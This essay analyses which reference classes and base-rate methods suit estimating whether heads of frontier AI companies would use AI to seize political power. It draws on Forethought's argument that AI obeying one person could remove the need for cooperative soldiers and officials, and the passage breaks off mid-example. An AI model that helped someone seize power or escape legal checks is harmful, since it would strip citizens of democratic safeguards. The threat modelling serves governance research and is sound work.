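# Which Reference Class Fits the Leaders of Frontier AI Companies?

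## The question and the people it concerns

A small number of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in each of them one person or a very small group makes the final decisions about what the company builds and who may use it. One question in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions can steer the technology, is how likely such a person is to use AI to seize political power. No head of an AI company has staged a coup, so any estimate of the probability has to rely on the record of other people, and it depends heavily on which people are chosen.

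Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, could be placed in several reference classes, which suggest different probabilities that he would try to seize power. Heads of large companies sometimes break securities or competition law but hardly ever try to overthrow a government, which suggests a probability close to zero. Altman also co-founded OpenAI, and founders have a reputation for ambition and bending rules, so classing him chiefly as a founder may raise the estimate somewhat. He sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and nonprofit leaders seem harmless as a group. He directs a technology that governments regard as strategic, which invites comparison with the people who controlled the first nuclear weapons. A critic who suspects him of wanting to rule would compare him with people who came to rule unlawfully, all of whom seized power by definition. That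 comparison rests on an accusation about motive, so starting from it assumes most of what the estimate should establish. The same comparisons could be made, with small changes, for Altman's rivals.

Press portraits influence which comparisons readers make. In *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) summarised a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, casting Dario Amodei of Anthropic as a survivalist, Altman as a seller, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a scientist. According to VandeHei, Amodei has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the bomb's use. Readers who accept that likeness will look for comparisons among atomic scientists, while those who share VandeHei's view that Altman wants size and speed above almost everything else will look among founders. These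 portraits are one journalist's summary of another's work, and even if they are right about temperament, they don't show what any of the three would do with a real chance at political power.

### Who runs the frontier companies

A *frontier AI lab leader* is a person with final or near-final say over a company that trains the most capable AI models. In late 2026, the American companies in question are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, SpaceX (through its AI division) and Meta. Although all five are called "AI labs", their legal forms differ.

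Altman runs OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out the structure adopted in October 2025, under which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace any of them at any time. When the structure took effect, the foundation held 26% of the shares and Microsoft roughly 27%. Agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California also gave the nonprofit a veto over new model releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. These are strong formal powers, but the foundation's directors are largely supervising a board on which they themselves sit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported in January that the foundation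 shared all but one of its board members with the company. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee. Altman holds one of the eight seats on the foundation's board and the other seven directors are independent, so the overlap does not give him control.

OpenAI is still a private company. In September Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the likely date in the first half of 2027.

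Anthropic, whose chief executive is Amodei, is also a public benefit corporation. It has gone public, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document it filed before the sale, describes how control is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A separate company belonging to the seven co-founders, among them Amodei and his sister Daniela, the president, holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, but the founders do not choose most of the board. A filing cannot establish how firmly the trust would act against a founder.

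Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no independent legal standing relevant here. Hassabis, long its public face, gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai is therefore the lab leader at Google by the definition above, though accounts of the field seldom include him. He answers to a board and to two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together have held a majority of Alphabet's votes for years.

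Elon Musk leads SpaceX, the rocket company that has absorbed xAI, the AI developer he founded, though The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) still called him xAI's chief in September. SpaceX is an ordinary for-profit corporation supervised by a board. It took on the disclosure duties of a listed company when it went public in June, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta is also a listed for-profit company with a board. Mark Zuckerberg is its founder, chairman and chief executive, and shares that carry ten votes each have given him a majority of the votes since the company listed in 2012, so the other shareholders cannot vote him out.

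These differences already narrow the choice of comparison. "Chief executive" fits all five leaders. "Founder" fits Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, but Pichai joined Google as an employee. "Head of a mission-driven body" fits Altman and Amodei at best, and each of them also runs a business with outside investors. The typical chief executive works for a board that can dismiss him. This is formally true of Altman but not, in any ordinary sense, of Zuckerberg, so we may learn little about Zuckerberg from the record of executives who feared dismissal.

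### Why anyone asks

The case for taking the question seriously comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI, and argues that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

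Its central reason is that every ruler so far, dictators included, has needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers apply force, civil servants carry out decisions, and workers keep the economy going, and these people can refuse. Forethought argues that mature democracies rarely see even attempted military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI could do the work of all these people and answered to one person, that person would no longer need to persuade them, and their reluctance would no longer be a safeguard. The people closest to such systems would be those who build them and those who command the institutions that use them.

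The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for taking control of a state, a level that Forethought placed well beyond the systems of early 2025. Some of the dangers it describes arise only once governments and armed forces rely on AI for essential work. Forethought considers the risk markedly higher if a single project is far ahead of the rest, but still serious when several companies are level. The argument does not depend on whether the state is a democracy.

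The report lists lab leaders because of what they might one day control, but its argument doesn't measure how many of them would want to use it. The three groups also start from different positions. A head of state already has lawful authority over an army and a general already commands part of one, whereas a company head would have to move from private business to control of a state. The report therefore gives a good reason to ask about lab leaders but very little help in judging how inclined they are to try to take control of a state, so people use comparison groups to judge that.

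### The terms of the estimate

A *reference class* is the group of past cases used to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case. The *base rate* is the number of cases in that class with the outcome divided by the total number of cases. A large count can therefore still mean a low base rate. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Dividing that count by the number of countries multiplied by the number of years gives a modest annual risk per country, while dividing it by the number of officers who served in those decades gives a minute risk per officer.

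A *prior* is the probability someone holds before counting any evidence about the particular person. Usually it is a base rate, sometimes one that its user has adjusted or blended from several classes. Evidence about the person then enters through a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule for combining them is short when the probabilities are in the form of odds:

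odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose some conduct is five times as probable in a person who would seize power as in one who would not. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, observing that conduct raises the odds from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%. With a prior of 1 in 10, it raises them from 1:9 to 5:9, or about 36%. Two people who agree on how strong the evidence is can still reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about seventy, because they started from different reference classes.

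It also helps to break the outcome into stages. *Opportunity* is whether a real chance to take power arises. *Willingness* is whether the person would try, given such a chance. *Success* is whether the attempt works. The probability of a successful seizure is the product of the three:

P(seizure) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given an attempt)

With invented figures of 10% for opportunity and 50% for success, raising willingness from 1% to 20% raises the product from 0.05% to 1%.

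The choice of reference class bears mainly on the middle term, because history includes a record of how people of a certain kind behaved when power came within reach. Whether an opportunity arises depends on how capable AI becomes, how far one company pulls ahead and how much of the state's work runs on its systems, and the history of founders or charity directors contains no information about any of these. Success depends on who resists and what means they have.

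Even that record should be read with care, because most base rates mix the stages together. The head of a supermarket chain who never attempted a coup may have been unwilling, or may have lacked the means. Forethought suggests that many people may be opportunists about power, who would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. If that is right, a clean record among people without opportunities is weak evidence about people who have them. It is also a reason for hope, according to the report, because most opportunists never try if opportunities never arise.

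### What counts as seizing power

*Seizing political power* means taking or keeping control of a state by means its law forbids, or escaping the checks that law sets. The first part covers cases such as officers arresting a government or a president cancelling an election and staying in office. When someone already in office unlawfully extends their power, it is called a *self-coup*. The second part covers anyone whom courts, regulators and legislatures can no longer restrain, even if that person never takes an official title. The relevant law is the law in force when the attempt began, because a successful usurper can rewrite it afterwards.

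This definition excludes much of what people dislike about powerful companies. Lobbying is lawful, and officials remain free to refuse, however much money is spent on it. A dominant firm may have enormous power over customers and competitors, and may even have broken competition law to get it, but a court can still fine it or break it up. A lab leader who won an election or accepted a government post would hold political power lawfully, and would meet the definition only by exceeding the powers of the office or refusing to give it up. Bribing a legislator is a crime, but it falls well short of controlling a state. Someone who counts all of these as seizures will estimate a much higher probability than someone who counts only coups, even if they agree about what the leaders are likely to do.

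The boundaries are less clear. Forethought distinguishes coups, in which elites use force or the threat of it, from backsliding, in which a head of state gradually removes checks while working inside the political system, often legally. In the extreme case, backsliding ends in a coup by the executive. Forethought also concedes that some conduct that could aid a coup differs only in degree from lawful activity such as lobbying, so the pattern may be visible only across many separate acts. Defiance of the law also varies in degree, from ignoring one court order to being able to ignore all of them, at which point a company has escaped the courts' control.

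A lab leader who helps someone else seize power is a harder case. If a president used a company's systems to stay in office unlawfully, and the chief executive knew, the president would be seizing power and the chief executive would be an accomplice. This could be as serious for the country as a chief executive seizing power, but the accomplice might act out of fear of the government or to keep a contract, without any desire to rule. The probability that a lab leader seizes power and the probability that one helps someone else do so therefore need separate estimates.

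## How to choose among reference classes and combine them

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among Altman's possible classes the *reference class problem*. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and its best-known treatment is in a 1949 book by Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies. Any person belongs to many groups, and the frequencies alone don't show which group to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the example of a life insurer. If it compares a customer only with people exactly like her, it has nobody to compare her with, but once it allows some differences, it has to decide which ones matter.

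The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects both the theory that equates probability with frequency and versions of the rival theories, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. He thought other versions escape the problem only because they leave it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's beliefs or actions.

Hájek split the reference class problem in two. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of an event really is when each class gives a different number. Hájek's answer is that a probability always depends on a condition, so there is no single number to find. The probability of a coup attempt given that someone is a chief executive may differ from the probability given that someone is a founder, without contradiction. The epistemological problem is which number to rely on for a forecast or a decision, and Hájek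 conceded that this problem remains. Calling the estimate a personal degree of belief does not remove it either. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argued that a doctor making a forecast for an individual patient still has to decide which objective considerations should shape that belief.

### Narrow classes and overlapping classes

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* illustrates it with a neighbour's dachshund called Flint. Someone who knows how common fleas are among dogs and among dachshunds should use the figure for dachshunds to estimate the chance that Flint has fleas, because it takes account of more of what they know about Flint.

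Anyone can construct a narrow class that gives the answer they want, so narrowness alone is not enough. Thorn's example is the class containing Flint and all the dachshunds that died before age twelve, in which almost no dog reaches twelve. Henry Kyburg, a philosopher of probability, noticed this problem in 1961. A class containing one lab leader and everyone who has ever staged a coup has the same defect, because whoever built it chose the other members for the outcome the forecast is supposed to predict.

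Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 60% of small-breed dogs live to at least twelve, and so do 40% of boarhounds. Flint belongs to both groups, but there are no figures for small boarhounds. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such a case and collecting data on the overlap. This is the normal situation for lab leaders. Founders overlap with chief executives, and both overlap with people who control a strategic technology. Only a handful of people belong to all three groups, and nobody has yet seen how they would behave with a real chance at power.

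Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a forecaster can often do better than stay silent. The example concerns Robert, who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor. Of the residents with south-facing apartments, 60% own a car; of the third-floor residents, 40% do. Suppose there are ten people in each group. Form every possible pair of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keep only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. That leaves 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of owners and 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of non-owners. Robert paired with himself must be among them, since he cannot both own a car and not own one. The set of matching pairs is also more specific than either original group, so by Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes it takes priority, and the probability that Robert owns a car is 24 in 48, or 50%. If r₁ and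 r₂ are the two base rates, the general formula is

probability = r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

A referee pointed out that the answer depends on how the groupings are constructed. With base rates of 75% and 25%, pairs give 50%, but triples that use the second group twice give 25%. Thorn excludes the triples by limiting the size of the groupings, but admits to knowing no direct and compelling argument for this limit, only an indirect one.

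The formula has a more practical problem with rare events. With base rates of 1% and 30%, it gives about 0.43%, which is lower than either. This happens because it treats 50% as neutral, so a rate of 30% counts against the outcome, even though a group in which 30% of people would try to seize power would be extraordinarily dangerous. John Pollock, another philosopher of probability, had proposed a formula that also uses how common the outcome is in general. It amounts to multiplying the odds from the two classes and dividing by the general odds. If one person in a thousand would try to seize power given the chance, Pollock's formula turns the same 1% and 30% into about 81%, because both rates are above the general rate and so count as evidence for the outcome. Thorn objects that Pollock's method gives peculiar results whenever the outcome is very rare or very common in general, but accepts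 that the general frequency can matter.

The two formulas turn the same pair of rates into 0.43% and 81%, so they don't help a forecaster much. Both also assume that the person certainly belongs to both classes. That is true of a founder who is also a chief executive, but a lab leader whom a critic calls a would-be ruler may not be one. Kyburg and Choh Man Teng had earlier proposed, more cautiously, that the probability lies between the two base rates. Here that range is 1% to 30%, which is hard to dispute but too wide to settle much.

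### Forecasts for thousands of people and forecasts for five

There has been more progress where the forecasts cover many people. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. Both models are right on average in every group that anyone has checked, yet they often disagree about individual patients. To test them, we can group the patients for whom the first model's estimate is clearly higher than the second's, and separately those for whom it is clearly lower. At least one of these groups is large enough to study. The models predict different average rates for that group, so at least one model must be wrong, and we can use the hospital's records to find out which and correct it. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. That error can't fall below zero, so the process ends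 fairly quickly, and the two models then seldom disagree by much.

In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases are enough to make two reasonably good models agree to within five percentage points for 95% of people. They call this resolving the problem "at scale" and say explicitly that it does not settle a forecast about a single person.

The method can't be applied to lab leaders because it requires observed outcomes among the people about whom the models disagree. Even if someone built a model covering millions of people, including the five leaders, the guarantee would still let two models disagree about 5% of the population, and all five leaders could be in that 5%. The tolerance is also too coarse. Estimates of 0.1% and 5% count as agreement, although they are very different risks for a coup attempt. Reducing both tolerances to 0.1%, with everything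 else unchanged, raises the number of cases required by the same formula from 34,000 to about 30 billion.

### Four tests of fit

No formula picks the class, so a forecaster has to judge which past cases resemble the new one in whatever produces the outcome. According to *Model Combination and Adjustment*, an essay on forecasting methods, a reference class works best when its causal structure is similar to that of the thing being predicted. Whether someone seizes power depends on having the chance, on what sort of person gets into that position, and on what holds them back. These three factors each give a test of fit, and a fourth test is whether the statistics count the outcome being forecast.

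*Opportunity* is whether members of the class ever had a real chance to take control of a state. If they did not, the base rate may understate how many would have tried given the chance.

*Selection* concerns how people entered the class. Investors, boards, voters and armies promote people for different qualities, so generals may differ from founders in ambition or obedience before any of them has power. Selection also concerns how cases entered the data. A historian who lists only coup leaders has selected on the outcome. An informative class has to cover everyone who was in the same position, including those who did nothing, whom historians have mostly forgotten.

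*Constraints* are whatever would stop or punish a member who tried, such as courts, boards, and subordinates who might refuse. If lab leaders come to face weaker constraints than the people in the class did, the figure from that class will be too low for them. Forethought's argument about AI replacing soldiers and officials is most relevant to this test.

The last test is the *outcome recorded*. Statistics on executives may count fraud convictions or dismissals, which are much more common than attempts to take over a state and may have different causes. Counts of successful coups, by contrast, understate willingness to attempt one because they leave out everyone who tried and failed.

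When a reference class fails a test, a forecaster can often tell in which direction its base rate is wrong, but seldom by how much. The forecaster can't simply discard every class that fails, because stricter matching usually leaves fewer cases, and a class of three people who match on everything may be less informative than a class of three hundred who match on most things.

### When nobody in the class has done it

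In some classes the number of recorded seizures may be zero. Dividing zero by the number of cases gives a base rate of zero, which would make the event impossible. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession* avoids this. If an outcome occurred s times in n cases, the rule puts its probability in the next case at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

so a clean record over n cases gives 1/(n + 2). The rule follows from assuming, before seeing any data, that every base rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. That is a strange thing to assume about coups. With no cases at all it gives 50%, and with few cases it still pulls the estimate upwards. A common alternative, which starts from an assumption proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives 4.5% after ten clean cases, where Laplace's rule gives 8.3%.

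The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the rate instead of a best estimate. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no occurrence in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5%, the usual statistical threshold, and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. For example, if the true rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing no occurrence in 100 cases would be less than 5%. The approximation is poor for very small n, so the limits below come from the exact equation.

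| Cases, none with the outcome | Laplace's estimate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 45% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

When the rules are used to estimate willingness, n should include only people who had an opportunity. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 chief executives have a clean record but only ten of them ever had a real chance to take power. Counting everyone gives a Laplace estimate of 0.01%, while counting only the ten gives 8.3%, with an upper limit of 26%. The other 9,990 executives are mainly evidence that such chances are rare. They are also weak evidence about willingness, because some people create their own chances by cultivating officers or building a following, and executives who never did so may not have wanted to.

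A list of opportunities compiled in hindsight will probably overrepresent those in which someone acted, because historians notice an attempted coup far more easily than a chance that somebody let pass. Both rules also assume that cases are independent, but ten generals who obeyed the same government during the same crisis count as fewer than ten independent cases, since each was watching the others.

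### Weighting several classes

When several classes fit in part, a forecaster can use all of them. With base rates b₁, b₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the mixture is

P = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each class's weight is the probability that the class is the right guide to the person in question. If one class has a base rate of 1% and another has a base rate of 30%, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a combined estimate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 raise it to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 9.7%.

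In the first mixture, the class with the higher rate has a tenth of the weight but contributes about three quarters of the total. If further research cut the lower rate from 1% to 0.1%, the mixture would fall only from 3.9% to about 3.1%, whereas moving another tenth of the total weight to the higher-rate class would add 2.9 percentage points. Most of the effort should therefore go into deciding how much weight to give the higher-rate class and whether its rate is really 30%.

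The base rates must also measure the same thing. The share of executives who attempted a coup depends partly on how rarely executives get the chance, but the share of generals who attempted one *when they had the chance* does not, so an average of the two has no clear meaning. Some weight may have to go to the possibility that none of the listed classes is a good guide, and that possibility has no base rate.

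It's easy to count the same evidence twice here. A forecaster who gives the higher class more weight because of a leader's past rule-breaking has already used that evidence and cannot also apply a likelihood ratio for it. It is cleaner to set the weights from the leader's position and use conduct only in the likelihood ratio.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

The argument for relying on reference classes comes from research on planning. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They take an *inside view*, forecasting from plans and scenarios for the case at hand, and their forecasts are too optimistic. The *outside view* starts from how similar cases turned out.

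Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes Kahneman's account of how he learned the difference. Some fifty years earlier, while writing a school textbook with colleagues at the Hebrew University, he asked everyone to write down when they would finish. All the answers were between 1.5 and 2.5 years. Kahneman then asked a colleague who was an expert on curricula how comparable groups had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, that he could think of none that had taken less than seven or eight years, and that the present group was slightly below average. Yet he had just given an optimistic estimate without using any of this knowledge.

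The outside forecast was very accurate, but in McKinsey Quarterly Kahneman called that a fluke and declined to count it as evidence for the method. He argued more generally that a properly chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the answer. Planners have taken up the method. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association's 2005 advice to use it alongside traditional forecasting on non-routine projects. Forecasting tournaments provide less direct evidence than people sometimes suppose. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training course by the team that won a large government-sponsored tournament. The course taught the outside view together with probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid bias, so the trial could not isolate the effect of any one.

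Critics object to extending the method from things with many close precedents, such as textbooks and building projects, to things with none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained that everyone who uses the outside view seems to arrive with a different class and a different answer. Critics call the resulting exchange "reference class tennis". One person says that lab leaders are chief executives, another replies that they are more like the people who built the atomic bomb, and neither has a reason to give way. *Model Combination and Adjustment* recounts that Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes in such cases and to draw only loose, qualitative conclusions. The economist Robin Hanson replied that people find it far too easy to invent new theories about matters they know little about. He would rather rely on categories that a substantial community of researchers has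 already found useful.

Hanson's advice offers some protection against classes chosen to fit a conclusion, but it does less to settle the choice here than it might elsewhere. Researchers have found "chief executive" a useful category for studying pay and fraud, and "military officer" a useful one for studying coups, but they were not trying to explain what a company head would do with the means to replace an army.

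Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and instead name the method they were using. He had heard people apply the phrase to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounded weird, and plain intuition. He thought it gave all these methods a good reputation that only reference classes had earned. Defenders of the phrase replied that most of these methods are similar, since each relies on how often a certain kind of claim or trend has held up. They added that tournament forecasters did well despite having many reference classes to choose from. However, those forecasters could find out within a few years whether they had chosen badly.

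Yudkowsky doubted that a change of vocabulary would help, because people could call any convenient comparison a reference class. By his test, an argument is an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other, however many members the class has. Much of the reasoning about lab leaders is analogy by that standard, because a person who controlled AI able to do the work of soldiers and civil servants would differ from the head of a bank or a supermarket chain more than those two differ from each other. An analogy can still be informative, but three hundred imperfectly analogous cases do not justify the narrow margin of error that three hundred true precedents would.

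*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends combining the classes, each weighted by its relevance, as a remedy for reference class tennis. The two players then no longer have to deny that the other's class is relevant, and they can measure how far apart they are. With the rates used above, the estimates of a player who gives the higher class a weight of 0.1 and one who gives it 0.3 differ by a factor of about two and a half. But the players can still argue about the weights and about which classes to include. Equal weights on a class at 1% and a class at 30% give 15.5%. If someone divides the first class into heads of banks, manufacturers and technology companies, each still at 1%, equal weighting gives 8.25%, although nobody has learned anything new about lab leaders.

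Election forecasters also combine several sources, and over many elections they learn which ones deserve more weight. Nobody can check the weights for lab leaders this way. But a forecaster can set the weights from the four tests before looking at the base rates, and use the same weights for every leader in the same position, regardless of their personal opinion of that leader. This makes it harder to choose weights to get a preferred answer, though it does not show that the weights are right.

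For hard cases, Kahneman suggested looking at more than one class and thinking further if they give different estimates, and he thought the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg would agree. Even after further thought, a forecaster may find that the evidence doesn't support any single weight. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, distinguished between evidence that requires someone to adopt a base rate as their probability and evidence that only permits it, and he allowed probability judgments to remain indeterminate. On that view, a forecaster who can justify any weight from 0 to 0.3 on the higher class, but has no reason to prefer one, may report a range from 1% to 9.7% without choosing a single number.

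## Chief executives, start-up founders and nonprofit heads

The worked examples so far used invented rates. Researchers have measured real rates for the three civilian classes to which lab leaders belong, but these are rates of fraud, theft and rule-breaking, because nobody collects figures on how many company heads would take over a state if they could. The measured rates still indicate how common serious misconduct is among people in comparable jobs, and they offer some evidence about what keeps it down.

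### Chief executives of large companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that in an average year 10% of large American public companies (95% interval: 7% to 14%) are committing securities fraud, which is, roughly, misleading investors about something important. They also estimated that about two thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected.

The collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen let researchers estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors, and those auditors, the press and investors betting on a fall in share prices all searched them for fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that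 began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. If the search exposed every fraud among Andersen's former clients, and those clients had cheated no more often than other companies, then the rate of exposed fraud among the other companies divided by the rate among Andersen's former clients gives the share of fraud that normally surfaces.

That share was about 33% for the kinds of misconduct that auditors are best placed to find. In an average year, 3.4% of companies had a fraud under way that later surfaced in a shareholders' lawsuit. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives the estimate of 10%.

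Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than other companies on any of eight measures. In 2004–2006, after the attention had faded, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The assumption that the search exposed every fraud is harder to believe, but if it missed some, the true rate is above 10%. The word "fraud" calls for more caution than the number, because every case in the data settled before a verdict. No court established intent, so Dyck and colleagues describe the frauds as alleged. Some cases also began with a different offence. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's.

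The estimate counts companies, and a company's fraud may be the work of a finance director or a division manager rather than the chief executive. An annual rate also doesn't translate directly into a rate per career, because it doesn't show whether the same companies commit fraud each year. If the same tenth of companies cheated every year, a chief executive who served for eight years would have a 10% chance of running a company that committed fraud in that time. If instead each fraud lasted two years and then another company, at random, began one, the chance would be more than a third.

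Pichai is the only lab leader who got the job as many heads of large listed companies do, by rising as an employee until a board chose him. More of the leaders face the same constraints as those heads. Alphabet and Meta have long faced the same kinds of auditors, securities regulators and shareholders' lawyers as the companies in the data. SpaceX and Anthropic have faced all of them only since listing their shares in 2026, and OpenAI will face more of them if it lists. But these people look for false accounts. An auditor checking revenue would probably not notice preparations to misuse an AI system, and a regulator who can fine a company for misleading investors has no particular means of stopping a coup.

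The fraud data also suggest that misconduct depends on circumstances as well as character. Citing earlier work, Dyck and colleagues note that companies start more frauds during booms, when monitoring is laxer and the rewards of cheating are greater. If willingness to take power responds to weak monitoring in the same way, the good behaviour of closely watched executives is a poor guide to how they would behave unwatched.

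### Start-up founders

Interest in how often founders commit fraud grew after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Ben West, who was active in that movement, wanted to know how often fast-growing companies turn out to be frauds. He chose companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in very young start-ups, because it is fairly open about which ones it funds. Altman belongs to this population because Y Combinator backed his first company, and he later ran Y Combinator itself.

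Of 3,951 companies, West found three that had closed over alleged fraud and two more whose business had suffered badly from such claims, or about 0.1% in total. He thought this figure too low to be useful, because small companies can cheat and fail without anyone bringing charges or writing about it. Three of the five had been worth more than $100 million, and he estimated that Y Combinator had backed about 400 companies of that size, which gives a rate of a little under 1%. West suspected that he had missed some cases, though probably not more than half, and settled on an estimate of 1–2%.

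With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15% to 2.2%, even if the search had missed no cases and the figure of 400 were exact. Almost half the companies on West's full list of cases sold financial services, so the rate for other kinds of start-up may be lower. Y Combinator may also screen out obvious frauds, which would lower the rate, but it picks companies that grow unusually fast, which may raise it. West could only guess that these two effects cancel out.

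These figures don't show that founders are five or ten times as honest as the heads of large companies, because West counted public allegations, while the 10% figure includes an estimate of fraud that nobody exposed. If only a third of start-up frauds surface, his 1–2% becomes 3–6%. The share that surfaces may well be even smaller in private companies, which have no public shareholders to sue them. Dyck and colleagues found that even among listed companies, securities fraud surfaced less often in the smaller ones (29% of the time) than in the larger ones (47%).

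Zenefits, a company on West's list, is an example of this kind of allegation. It sold health insurance to small businesses through its software, and a 2016 internal investigation found that its licensing did not comply with the law. Its founder and chief executive had written a browser extension that helped staff get around the training California required of people who sell insurance. The purpose was evidently to grow faster. Zenefits itself reported the problem to regulators, and the founder resigned, so the ordinary constraints on a chief executive worked once someone investigated.

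*Smart and Illicit* (Levine and Rubinstein, 2016) examines what kind of people become founders. It uses an American survey that has followed 12,686 people since 1979, when they were 15 to 22 years old. In 1980 the survey asked them about their dealings with the police and about acts such as shoplifting, damaging property, using force to obtain things and selling drugs. Levine and Rubinstein combined the answers to 20 questions into an index of illicit activity. To separate entrepreneurs from self-employed carpenters and truck drivers, they looked at people who later owned incorporated businesses, a legal form that suits large and risky investments.

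These owners had scored 0.2 standard deviations higher on the index than salaried workers. They were twice as likely to have reported taking something by force and almost 40% more likely to have been stopped by the police. People who scored high on both the index and an aptitude test were the most likely to become incorporated owners, and they also tended to see larger gains in earnings once they owned a business. The index was not strongly related to answers to a later question about financial risk, so it did not simply measure a taste for risk.

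A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen owner would outscore a randomly chosen employee about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The answers are self-reported, and the median business in the study had two employees. It is reasonable to infer that founders include somewhat more early rule-breakers than salaried staff do. The study cannot show that the most successful founders were the worst-behaved teenagers, and it does not address whether teenage shoplifting predicts anything about political power in middle age.

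### Breaking rules to win a market

For some start-ups, changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Barry and Pollman (2016) call this "regulatory entrepreneurship" in their paper of the same name. Established companies had usually lobbied to protect businesses that were already legal. Companies such as Uber and Airbnb instead entered markets where the law was unclear or plainly against them, and in some cases broke it while trying to change it. They tried to grow "too big to ban" before regulators could respond. When officials did respond, the companies asked their customers for political support.

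Uber's dispute with New York City in 2015 is the most detailed example. Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to cap the growth of services like Uber's. The company offered free rides to people willing to protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app that predicted a 25-minute wait for a car under the mayor's plan and led users to a petition. Users and drivers sent City Hall more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the cap for the time being.

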